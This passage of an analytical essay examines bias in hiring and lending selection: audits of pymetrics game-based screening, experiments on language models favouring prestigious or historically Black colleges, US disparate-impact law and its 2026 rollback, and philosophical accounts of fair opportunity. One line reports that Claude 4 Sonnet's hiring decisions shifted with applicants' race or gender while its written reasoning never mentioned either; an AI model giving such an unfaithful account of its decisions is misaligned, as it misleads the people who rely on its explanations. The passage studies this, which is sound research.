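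Many employers now leave the first round of selection to software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one vendor, pymetrics, from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

The tool assessed applicants through up to 16 online games, not résumés. The games measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who played like the staff. It recommended 58% of applicants for the average position, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

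Bommasani and colleagues compared the recommendations with the four-fifths benchmark, which US regulators use to flag a job if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's rate. They also required the difference to be statistically significant. With all positions pooled, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, above the benchmark. When they looked at each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below the benchmark for Black applicants.

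An invented example with two positions shows how pooling can hide this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Position 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.92 |

A Black applicant for position 2 gains nothing from the tool's generosity to other people at position 1.

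About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions below the benchmark, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary from Stanford HAI, gives the 26% as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have gone forward.

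With so many positions, a few would fall below the benchmark by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this. Without the correction, the share of positions counted as below the benchmark rises from 10.6% to 17.6%. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the study may have missed other affected positions.

The tool had no information about degrees or college names, so they cannot have directly caused the disparity. Schooling may still have contributed indirectly, since it could affect how people play games that involve speed and planning. The staff whom the models learned to imitate may also have got their own jobs partly because of their degrees. The study tests neither possibility. It also has no data on job performance, so it can't show whether the games measured something the employers needed. According to its summary, such tools "increase racial bias", but the study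 does not compare the tool with how the same employers would have hired without it.

Shared software can also lead several employers to reject the same applicant. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. The vendor stores each person's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so an applicant can't start over with the next employer. In the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, by contrast, rejections by different employers looked independent. A vendor that marked down the same colleges for all its clients could create the same problem for those colleges' graduates, and the iterated audit described earlier suggests how much a lost first job can harm them later.

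### The college name as a sign of quality

Newer screening tools use language models, which can read a whole résumé, including the name of the college. *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities* (Ranjan and Gupta, 2024) asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to invent profiles of staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard appeared about 72 times in total per 100 invented profiles, compared with fewer than 9 times per 100 real employees on LinkedIn. A person with two degrees from these universities counts twice, which is how GPT-3.5 could reach 117 per 100. The result is mainly of historical interest, because these models are long out of date and inventing profiles is a different task from judging applicants.

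Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, later gave 11 models pairs of short hiring cases that were identical except for a mark of prestige, such as a credential from MIT rather than "State University". The decision changed in 10.9% of pairs, compared with about 5% when the researchers made trivial changes to the wording. Changing the applicant's name to one associated with another race made no more difference than the trivial changes. The hiring result comes from only about 110 pairs, or roughly 12 changed decisions, and it counts changes in both directions.

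Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, found a smaller effect. Four models scored applicants from MIT about 0.3 points higher on a ten-point scale than otherwise identical applicants from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. A second experiment separated prestige from country, and prestige alone raised hiring scores by 0.16 points. A gap that small would matter mainly to applicants near a cutoff, though there may be many of them when hundreds apply for one job.

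Both pairs of researchers describe this as bias, but their experiments show only that the college name affects the decision. They don't test whether the name predicts good work. If it does, a model that ignores it loses some accuracy, but one that uses it partly rewards applicants for their parents' income.

A model may rely less on education when it has better information. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects. A master's degree instead of a bachelor's made little difference, while missing experience and a lack of previous projects on the platform lowered scores most. The profiles listed each freelancer's skills, experience and past ratings, so a degree was less useful as a proxy for ability. The test compared levels of degree but did not include college names.

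Basu and Chakraborty also tried a system in which the model only copied relevant facts from the application into a form, and fixed rules made the decision. In hiring, changing the mark of prestige no longer changed any decision. This works only if the form and the rules leave prestige out, so someone still has to decide whether to include it.

### The college name as a sign of race

Some college names also suggest an applicant's race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed identifying details from real résumés and added one line about membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models they tested favoured applicants from the Black colleges.

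To find out whether the models were responding to race, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations:

1. They gave each model texts about people of different races and recorded its average internal activity for each group. The difference between the averages gave a "direction" that represents race inside the model.
2. While the model read a résumé, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

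The preference for the Black colleges mostly disappeared. Because the direction came from separate texts, this is good evidence that the models had been treating the college as a sign of race. Karvonen and Marks accept that a college can also signal prestige or region. But Georgetown and Emory are at least as selective as the two Black colleges, so a preference for prestige would probably have favored Georgetown and Emory.

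The models also favoured Black applicants when names revealed race, though there was almost no gap with simple prompts that warned against discrimination. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company description or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

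This preference varies with the model and the wording of the job advertisement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language and marked them down when it emphasised "cultural fit".

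Some experiments vary a college's prestige and its association with race together, so a score difference between Harvard and Howard could come from either. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, for example, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) replaced the colleges on résumés with Ivy League, historically Black, women's or lesser-known ones. The college had a statistically significant effect on Llama 3.1's scores in 40% of occupations, but almost no effect on GPT-4o's. Even for Llama 3.1, average scores for historically Black and Ivy League colleges differed by about 0.03 points or less on a ten-point scale.

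Most audits of hiring models change only the applicant's name and keep the education the same. These audits can detect direct discrimination, but a model could pass them and still reject graduates of little-known colleges that admit many students from poor schools. A model that favors Howard graduates would probably not help the hypothetical applicant from a small public college, and one that favors MIT graduates would put her at a disadvantage.

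## When does the law allow these criteria?

An employer that prefers graduates of well-known colleges may treat every applicant alike and still turn away far more Black applicants than white ones. The legality of this in the United States depends on whether the relevant law covers a rule's effects or only the motives behind it. Two Supreme Court cases from North Carolina illustrate the problem, and both involved unequal schools.

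### A literacy test after segregated schools

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests for voters wherever fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted in the 1964 presidential election. Gaston County, one of these places, sued to bring its test back. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), the county had to prove that over the previous five years its test had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying people the vote because of race.

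The justices accepted that the county had run its latest registration, in 1962, fairly. The federal government's case was about the schools:

- Between 1908 and 1929, when about 45% of the voting-age population had been of school age, Black teachers earned between 20% and 50% of white teachers' salaries.
- In 1919, 98% of white teachers and 5% of Black teachers qualified for a regular state certificate. The other Black teachers had a permit to teach "until someone can be found who is competent".
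- School property was worth 20% to 40% as much per Black pupil as per white pupil. It was still worth only a third as much in 1948–49, when salaries were almost equal.

The Court inferred that fewer children from such schools would reach any given level of literacy. The county's only witness on this point was the Black principal of a Black high school, who testified that the county's schools could have taught any child to read well enough to pass. He had arrived in 1932, when some of the worst gaps were already shrinking. The lower court found him unpersuasive.

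The county also objected that this reasoning would stop any Southern county from ever getting its test back, since they had all segregated their schools. The Court replied that it was relying on evidence about Gaston County, and that another county could still show that segregation had made no appreciable difference to its residents' literacy. Finally, the county argued that it had since made its schools more equal. The Court answered that this would help Black children when they reached voting age, but "does nothing for their parents".

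The reasoning is hard to apply to lenders and employers, because the Voting Rights Act explicitly covered a test's effects and the county that required literacy had also run the schools. The Court declined to decide what would happen if no government was responsible for the difference in education.

### A diploma at a power station

Duke Power had its own history of discrimination, though it had never set a school's budget. Its Dan River power station had 95 workers, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any of the other four departments. The plaintiffs' schooling ranged from third grade to high school graduation, according to the North Carolina African American Heritage Commission's *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

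Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment, took effect on 2 July 1965. That year Duke Power stopped confining Black workers to the Labor Department, but it required a high school diploma for a transfer out. From 2 July, new workers also had to pass two aptitude tests to get into any other department. The company later let existing workers without a diploma qualify by passing two tests instead. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971) reports that in North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. It also cites another case in which 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed an employer's set of tests that included Duke Power's two. Duke Power's pass marks would have excluded about half of all high school graduates.

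The lower courts found no intention to discriminate in Duke Power's new requirements, and the company paid two thirds of the tuition for workers who went back to high school. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that good intentions weren't enough. If a requirement excludes Black workers, the employer has to show that it is related to job performance. Duke Power had never seriously studied whether its requirements met that test. White workers without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule had continued to do well and get promoted.

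The justices traced the gap to segregated schools and cited *Gaston County*, but they gave that history less weight than they had in that case. They wrote that Congress did not order employers to hire anyone "simply because he was formerly the subject of discrimination". Duke Power could probably have kept its diploma requirement if diplomas had predicted job performance, however unequal the schools that awarded them. Under *Griggs*, an employer has to drop a criterion that doesn't predict job performance, but it can keep a predictive one that reflects past discrimination. The Court left open whether employers may also test for jobs that a worker might be promoted to later.

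### The disparate-impact test

In 1991 Congress wrote the *Griggs* approach into Title VII. Courts now apply it in three steps:

1. **Disparity.** The person suing identifies a practice, such as a degree requirement, and shows that it excludes one group at a substantially higher rate. She doesn't have to prove that anyone intended this.
2. **Business necessity.** The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
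3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** Even if the employer succeeds, the person suing can win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Suppose a worker challenges a degree requirement for production supervisors. The first step would probably be easy, because a much smaller share of Black adults than of white adults have a bachelor's degree. The second would be hard for the employer if, like many in Fuller and Raman's survey, it finds that experienced workers without degrees do about as well as those with them. At the third step, the worker could propose requiring relevant experience instead. Experience also carries the effects of earlier hiring discrimination, as the iterated audit showed, so the worker would need figures to prove that an experience requirement produces a smaller disparity.

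Federal agencies published the four-fifths benchmark in 1978 as a guide for the first step. The ratio in *Griggs* was 0.35 for diplomas and 0.10 for the test, both far below 0.8. The benchmark is less helpful with small numbers or very high pass rates. An employer that hires 3 of 10 white applicants and 2 of 10 Black applicants has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more Black applicant would remove the gap. If 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants pass a test, the ratio is 0.92, even though Black applicants fail five times as often. Courts therefore also consider whether a difference is statistically significant.

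### Limits on closing the gap

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution prohibits only intentional discrimination. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had failed a test of verbal skill at about four times the rate of white applicants, but nobody had shown that the city used the test to exclude them. Disparate-impact claims therefore depend on ordinary laws and regulations, which a later government can change.

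It is safest for an employer to look for a fairer exam before anyone takes one, since it can't cancel the results merely because they show a disparity. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of its firefighter promotion exams after Black candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled 5–4 that this was intentional discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

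Selectors also have little freedom to make up for unequal schooling by using race directly. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority accepted that race may be used to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, but not discrimination in society at large. A college therefore can't give Black applicants extra credit because Black pupils in general had poorer schools. It may consider an applicant's own account of how race affected her life, if it judges her as an individual.

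These limits also prevent most American selectors from using the approach that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race. In lending, according to the Federal Reserve's 2008 commentary on the credit rules, age was the only protected characteristic that a scoring system could include, and only if it didn't count against elderly applicants.

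### An income standard under Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally covered discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race and other characteristics in 1976. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. From 1977 until July 2026, these rules applied the *Griggs* approach to credit under the name "effects test".

The official commentary gave the example of a bank whose minimum income requirement for an overdraft line of credit excludes women and minority applicants at a higher rate. The commentary said the requirement would likely be permissible if the bank could show that it was related to creditworthiness for that level of credit. So a lender did not have to ignore income just because unequal schooling had lowered it.

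The condition about the level of credit still mattered. The hypothetical applicant would spend 12% of her $46,000 salary on payments for a $40,000 loan. A lender could easily defend a minimum income that ensured borrowers could afford the payments. If the lender required an income of $100,000 for the same loan, the payments would take only about 5% of the lowest qualifying salary, and the lender would have to explain why people earning $46,000 were too risky.

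The commentary also warned that neutral inputs in credit scores could be open to challenge. A college's default rate would probably pass the second step for new borrowers. The third step would be harder to pass for refinancing, because the lender could use the applicant's own payment record instead.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can change what federal agencies enforce. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints, though workers can still sue their employers themselves.

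The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B in 2011, went further in November 2025 by proposing to remove the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

Regulation B has not included the effects test since 21 July 2026. A lender still violates the regulation if it designs or applies a neutral input as a proxy, intending to disadvantage a protected group. To challenge a scorecard like Earnest's under this standard, a regulator would need evidence of why the company included default rates. Showing that the scorecard had an unequal effect, or that the company failed to test for one, would not be enough.

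The new rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes. These programmes, which let lenders offer loans to groups that would otherwise be refused or get worse terms, were the main way for a lender to take past discrimination into account openly.

### Does the credit act cover effects?

The legal argument is mostly about wording. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court ruled that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact if their text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits their purpose. Title VII meets the first condition because it bars employers from classifying workers in ways that would "deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities. The credit act only makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and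 other characteristics. The CFPB concludes that it covers only intentional discrimination.

Opponents rely on the act's history. When Congress extended it in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. Eight federal agencies endorsed that view in 1994, and Congress has amended the act since without rejecting it. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, makes these points in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It also argues that *Griggs* interpreted the same phrase, "on the basis of". That argument is weak because the phrase comes from the Court's summary of what Congress wanted, while the provision the Court was interpreting uses "because of" alongside the words about effects.

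I think the text favors the CFPB, although the history favors its opponents. The CFPB argues that the text should count for more, and the current Supreme Court may well agree. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, expects the dispute to reach the Court and suggests that the conservative majority could side with the CFPB.

The two sides also disagree about what the effects test does in practice. The CFPB worries that it pushes lenders to think about race when they write their policies, and that uncertainty about liability discourages cheaper or newer methods. One industry commenter said that lenders already have every incentive to find creditworthy borrowers. That incentive gives lenders good reason to drop policies that needlessly turn away profitable customers. The argument is weaker when a fairer model is slightly less accurate, as in Upstart's dispute with its monitor, because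 the lender then has a reason to keep the less fair one.

Opponents reply that complex models make discrimination harder to find without looking at results. A few commenters asked the CFPB whether lenders could still lawfully estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. If lenders decide they can't, they will lose the only practical way to detect many disparities, including intentional ones.

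### The lawsuits

Four organisations sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026: the National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI. The last two help lenders test their models for disparities, so they have a commercial interest in the effects test. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart, helps represent the plaintiffs. They argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority, allowed only 32 days for comments over a holiday period and analysed costs and benefits poorly. The CFPB replies that the number and detail of the comments show people had enough time. Lisa Rice, president of the National Fair Housing Alliance, objects that neither the statute nor the court decisions had changed.

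The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The rule is therefore likely to stay in force into 2027.

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent them, cites evidence that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with the same income and credit score. That may well show discrimination, but lenders who treat equal files differently because of race still break the law under the new rule. The effects test matters most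 for racial gaps already in the files, such as those in income and credit score.

### Which routes remain?

| Decision | Main federal law | Disparate-impact claims in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Title VII | Workers can sue; the federal enforcement agency has stepped back |
| Mortgage or home equity loan | Fair Housing Act | Borrowers can sue |
| Student, car or personal loan | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Excluded by Regulation B, though courts could read the act differently |
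| College admission | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Applicants can't sue on this ground, under a 2001 Supreme Court ruling |

In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act. Even without that regulation, borrowers could rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the act itself allows disparate-impact claims. Since a 2024 ruling, courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a borrower can still argue that the credit act covers disparate impact. She would have to persuade a judge to reject the CFPB's reading that it does not.

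The Fair Housing Act covers the hypothetical applicant's student loan refinancing only if her home secures the new loan. Her best protection may therefore be state law, which depends on where she lives. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws on credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that practices with a disparate impact may break state law, and in May 2026 Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its fair housing law.

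Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest less than three months after the executive order. New Jersey issued detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and mortgage bankers have sued the state over them. Supporters can argue that state rules fill the gap left by federal agencies, but a lender that operates nationally has to meet different standards for the same model.

### Indirect discrimination in the UK and the EU

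British law has a similar test for *indirect discrimination*. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts people of one race at a particular disadvantage and the selector can't show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The act covers jobs, education and services, including loans for purposes other than housing. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants passed a test required for promotion at less than half the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the civil servants didn't have to explain the cause, although the employer could still try to justify the test. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 sets a similar standard for race in employment, education, and goods and services.

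The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they decide admission to education, select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must examine the data for possible biases, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

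## When is it fair to select on them?

A lender that sets a minimum income may be acting within the law and still treating some applicants unfairly. Worse schools lowered the incomes and test scores of people who had no say in where they went to school. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, a lender, employer or college owes them for that.

### Equal rules and equal prospects

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, a society has equality of opportunity when people get their positions through some form of competition that everyone may enter on equal terms. People disagree about what counts as equal terms.

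Under *formal* equality of opportunity, a selector should judge applicants by the qualifications they have now and ignore race, sex and family connections. In the earlier example of groups A and B, accepting everyone who scores at least 1 meets this standard, provided that the score measures what the place requires. It doesn't matter that members of group A pass more than twice as often as members of group B. The practical advantages of this version are that patients and customers get the most capable people available, and the selector doesn't need to know anything about applicants' childhoods.

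The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the weakness of open competition in 1962 with an imaginary society that honours its warriors and recruits them only from rich families. Reformers open the contest to everyone and choose the strongest. Rich families still supply nearly all the warriors, because the other families are too badly fed to compete.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that an open contest is not enough. *Fair* equality of opportunity also requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The single cutoff fails this standard because people from group B pass far less often than equally able people from group A.

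Rawls meant his principle for a society's institutions taken together, above all its schools and its rules on inherited wealth. The hypothetical applicant's high school was unjust by that standard, but the principle gives little guidance to the lender who reads her file 20 years later. The principle also compares people who are equally willing to try, although Rawls acknowledged that family and social circumstances affect that willingness.

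### Comparing people with the same start

The economist John Roemer built his theory around this difficulty. His *Equality of opportunity* (2002) attributes a person's results to circumstances, effort and government policy. Circumstances are the things society decides not to hold people responsible for, such as their parents' education, while effort covers the actions it does hold them responsible for. People with the same circumstances form a *type*.

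Roemer then needs a way to compare effort between types. In his example, effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type, so three quarters of the advantaged type exert more effort than anyone in the disadvantaged type. Roemer therefore measures effort by a person's rank within her type. He holds her responsible for her effort relative to others in her type, but not for her type's average effort.

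The same reasoning applies to test scores. Group B's scores are group A's shifted down by 0.5. A person from group B who scores 0.5 and a person from group A who scores 1.0 are both at the 84th percentile of their own group, so Roemer would count them as having tried equally hard. A person from group A who scores 0.5 is only at the 69th percentile. A selector who followed this reasoning would set cutoffs of 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B, and would accept 15.9% of each group.

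Roemer applies the theory to competition for places, such as university admissions, as well as to public spending. A fair policy, on his account, brings people who hold the same rank within different types as close as possible to the same result. He and the economist Julian Betts calculated how American schools in the late 1960s would have had to divide their money to do this for men's later wages. With an average budget of about $2,500 per pupil in 1989 dollars, sons of the least educated parents would have needed $5,360 each, and sons of parents with some college $1,110.

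This plan would have reduced Black men's share of the lowest-paid fifth only from 38.1% to 35.3%. Betts and Roemer then included race in the types. Black boys with better-educated parents would have received $16,260 each, partly because there were so few of them that helping them cost little, while white boys with better-educated parents would have received $679. The gap is this large because Betts and Roemer estimated that school spending had very little effect on wages. The later studies of court orders found larger effects, which would make the necessary differences in spending smaller, but the answer would still depend heavily on which circumstances went into the types.

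### Does income or a degree show effort?

Employers often treat a degree as a sign of hard work, and many people see a high income the same way. This is partly right when comparing people of the same type. If two pupils from similar families went through the same underfunded school and only one finished a degree, effort probably had something to do with it. In the earlier example of two schools with equally persistent pupils, the underfunded school's graduates were twice as likely to be persistent as its non-graduates.

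A comparison between types is much weaker evidence, because the same effort can bring different results. Persistent pupils at the underfunded school finished a degree half as often as persistent pupils at the other school. Income also depends on what employers will pay for, so a care worker may work as hard as a software engineer for a third of the salary.

Circumstances also influence effort. In Bohren and colleagues' laboratory experiment, people who expected unfair pay worked less. Roemer gives an extreme example in a Boston Review essay, where he argues that if all 60-year-old steelworkers had smoked for thirty years, a steelworker never really had the option not to smoke. The hypothetical applicant wanted to study engineering but went to a high school without a physics teacher. If no one from that school ever became an engineer, her business degree is poor evidence of how hard she tried.

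Ranking people within types corrects for both problems, but only if the types account for every circumstance that matters. Roemer counts all remaining differences as effort, and admits that these include luck, natural talent and circumstances that nobody measured. Suppose income within a type depends equally and independently on effort, luck and unmeasured circumstances such as illness. A person at the 84th percentile of income would then have an expected effort at only about the 72nd percentile.

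Dividing people into finer types reduces this error. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, describes how one could divide a population of a million into 128 types by race, sex, IQ, parents' income and rural or urban background. Sweden's records are detailed enough for more than a thousand types. A typical employer or college knows far less about its applicants.

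Roemer's critics also question whether a person's rank within their type measures effort, even when the types are defined correctly. Roemer accepts that an advantaged man and a disadvantaged woman at the same rank count as having tried equally hard, even if the man studied for many more hours. This makes sense if her circumstances made studying harder, but it assumes that the two types would have tried equally hard in equal circumstances, which nobody can observe.

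The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Norman Daniels object that checking how responsible people were for their position is intrusive and demeaning. Roemer replies that a government can learn what it needs from a small random sample and then treat everyone alike. That works for a health budget, but a college ranking applicants within types would have to ask every applicant about their circumstances. The economist Marc Fleurbaey, in *Equal opportunity, reward and respect for preferences*, raises the separate concern that such a theory can be too harsh on people who end up badly off.

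Roemer argues that people are not responsible for what they do before an age of moral consent, perhaps 16. Everything a child does before that age, including schoolwork, then counts as a circumstance. On this view, most of the record that a 17-year-old sends to a college shows nothing about effort in Roemer's sense. He adds that one could hold children increasingly responsible as they get older, which would give the last years of school some weight.

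A degree or an income is usually weak evidence of effort unless the selector compares people from very similar backgrounds. Many selectors don't need evidence of effort. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and an applicant may repay whether or not she worked hard for her salary.

### Building on a past wrong

A selector may have a moral reason to hesitate even if its data are accurate and it does not claim to reward effort. The law professor Deborah Hellman calls this the anti-compounding injustice principle. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she argues that accurate data can record injustice, because people who were treated unjustly often do have fewer skills or less money as a result.

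Hellman gives the example of Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because officials divided school money unjustly. An employer that rejects Aliyah for her poor skills *compounds* the injustice, because it acts on an effect of that injustice and makes her worse off again. In another example, Darnell earns less because employers discriminated against him, and his low pay helped to cause his poor credit record. A lender that refuses him a mortgage because of that record also compounds the injustice.

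The idea appeared earlier in case law. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) starts from a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court barred a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. In the passage Hellman quotes, the court treated carrying past discrimination into the present as continuing discrimination, except where "safety and efficiency" required it.

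Hellman's principle gives a selector one reason against a decision, but other reasons can outweigh it. She accepts that it may help only applicants who fall just short of the standard.

An employer could reply that it never set the budget of Aliyah's school. Hellman agrees that the state is more to blame, but notes that the employer chooses its own criteria and how to weigh them. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, finds Hellman's reply unconvincing. He imagines a prison that uses a personality test to decide who is safe to release, and a prisoner who does badly on it because he was abused as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so the prison is not using the abuse against him. Eidelson contrasts this with a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner beat her. The insurer's price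 depends directly on the wrong, and people can reasonably take it as a sign that the insurer finds the wrong acceptable. Hellman has answered that their intuitions may differ.

Eidelson's distinction helps to compare credit inputs. Income would help predict repayment even in a perfectly just society. A college's default rate would probably be less informative in such a society, because some of the difference in default rates between colleges comes from their students' unequal schooling and family wealth. So even Eidelson's narrower version of the objection has some force against using default rates.

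Eidelson's own objection to accurate selection is based on its consequences. When race is correlated with poverty, employers use race as a clue to skill, and people who expect this have less reason to acquire skills. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks spread each person's setback to others, and stigma makes the public less willing to help. Selecting the best-qualified applicants keeps race and poverty linked. Eidelson therefore thinks selectors should give some weight to changing this, and that the argument would be just as strong if the link had arisen innocently.

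The two theories favour different people. A white applicant from a poor, unjustly funded district has a claim under Hellman's principle but not under an argument about racial patterns. A wealthy Black immigrant who has suffered little injustice would be in the opposite position. Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* describes a third account, by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. He thinks Hellman's cases are better explained by a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off. Under that duty, an employer has a reason to hesitate before rejecting Aliyah even for something unrelated to her schooling, such as being unable to work on Saturdays.

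### Who bears the cost?

A selector that overlooks a weakness in an applicant's file may shift the burden to someone else. In insurance, Hellman would spread the cost among all customers. Suppose 2% of an insurer's customers are victims of domestic abuse, and their claims cost twice as much as other people's. Charging everyone the same would raise the other customers' premiums by 2%. A single insurer that did this could lose customers to its competitors, so she favours laws that bind all insurers. According to a 2015 law journal article she cites, 42 states had laws against at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against abuse victims.

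A bank can spread the cost of a few extra defaults in a similar way, although the number of defaults also matters to its depositors and other borrowers. A hospital can't spread the risk of a poor surgeon, because all of it falls on the person having the operation. Roemer recognises that his theory has a similar limit, since it deals with fairness between people competing for positions and leaves out the people who depend on the winners.

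Relaxed lending criteria may also harm the borrowers. Eidelson describes a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria and lends to more Black applicants, many of whom default and lose their homes. They could end up worse off than if the bank had refused them, and the racial pattern of inequality could get worse too. In that case his own theory would favour the stricter criteria.

### If nearly every input has an unjust history

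Hellman's principle could apply to almost everything in an applicant's file. She imagines Darnell's lender replacing income with credit history, health and marital status, and explains how discrimination may have affected all of them. Selectors also rarely know why an individual has a low score. Hellman replies that a reasonable belief that discrimination contributed to it is enough to give them a reason against using the score, and that this reason gets stronger as the belief becomes more probable. But if she is right, the lender has some reason against every input it could use, and it still has to choose among them.

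The principle is more useful for comparing inputs than for banning them. In the earlier lending example, the college's default rate hardly changed the estimated risk for a borrower with a clean ten-year credit record. A lender that dropped it would lose almost no accuracy and would remove one way that unequal schooling makes loans more expensive. But without income data, the lender couldn't tell who can afford the payments.

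The principle also covers only people who suffered a wrong. It gives a lender no reason to discount the strong file of a white applicant whose father went to college on the GI Bill, though that advantage also matters when applicants compete. Lippert-Rasmussen's broader objection, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, is that losing out on one particular benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. This is a good reason not to judge each selection decision in isolation, but it does little to justify rejecting applicants in a society whose overall distribution partly results from segregated schools.

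### Two assumptions about the data

People who agree about all these principles can still disagree about a selection rule because they make different assumptions about its data. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe two common assumptions about how a selector's measurements are related to the qualities, or constructs, that it cares about:

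- **"What you see is what you get"**: the measurements reflect the real qualities, so a gap in scores is a gap in what the selector cares about.
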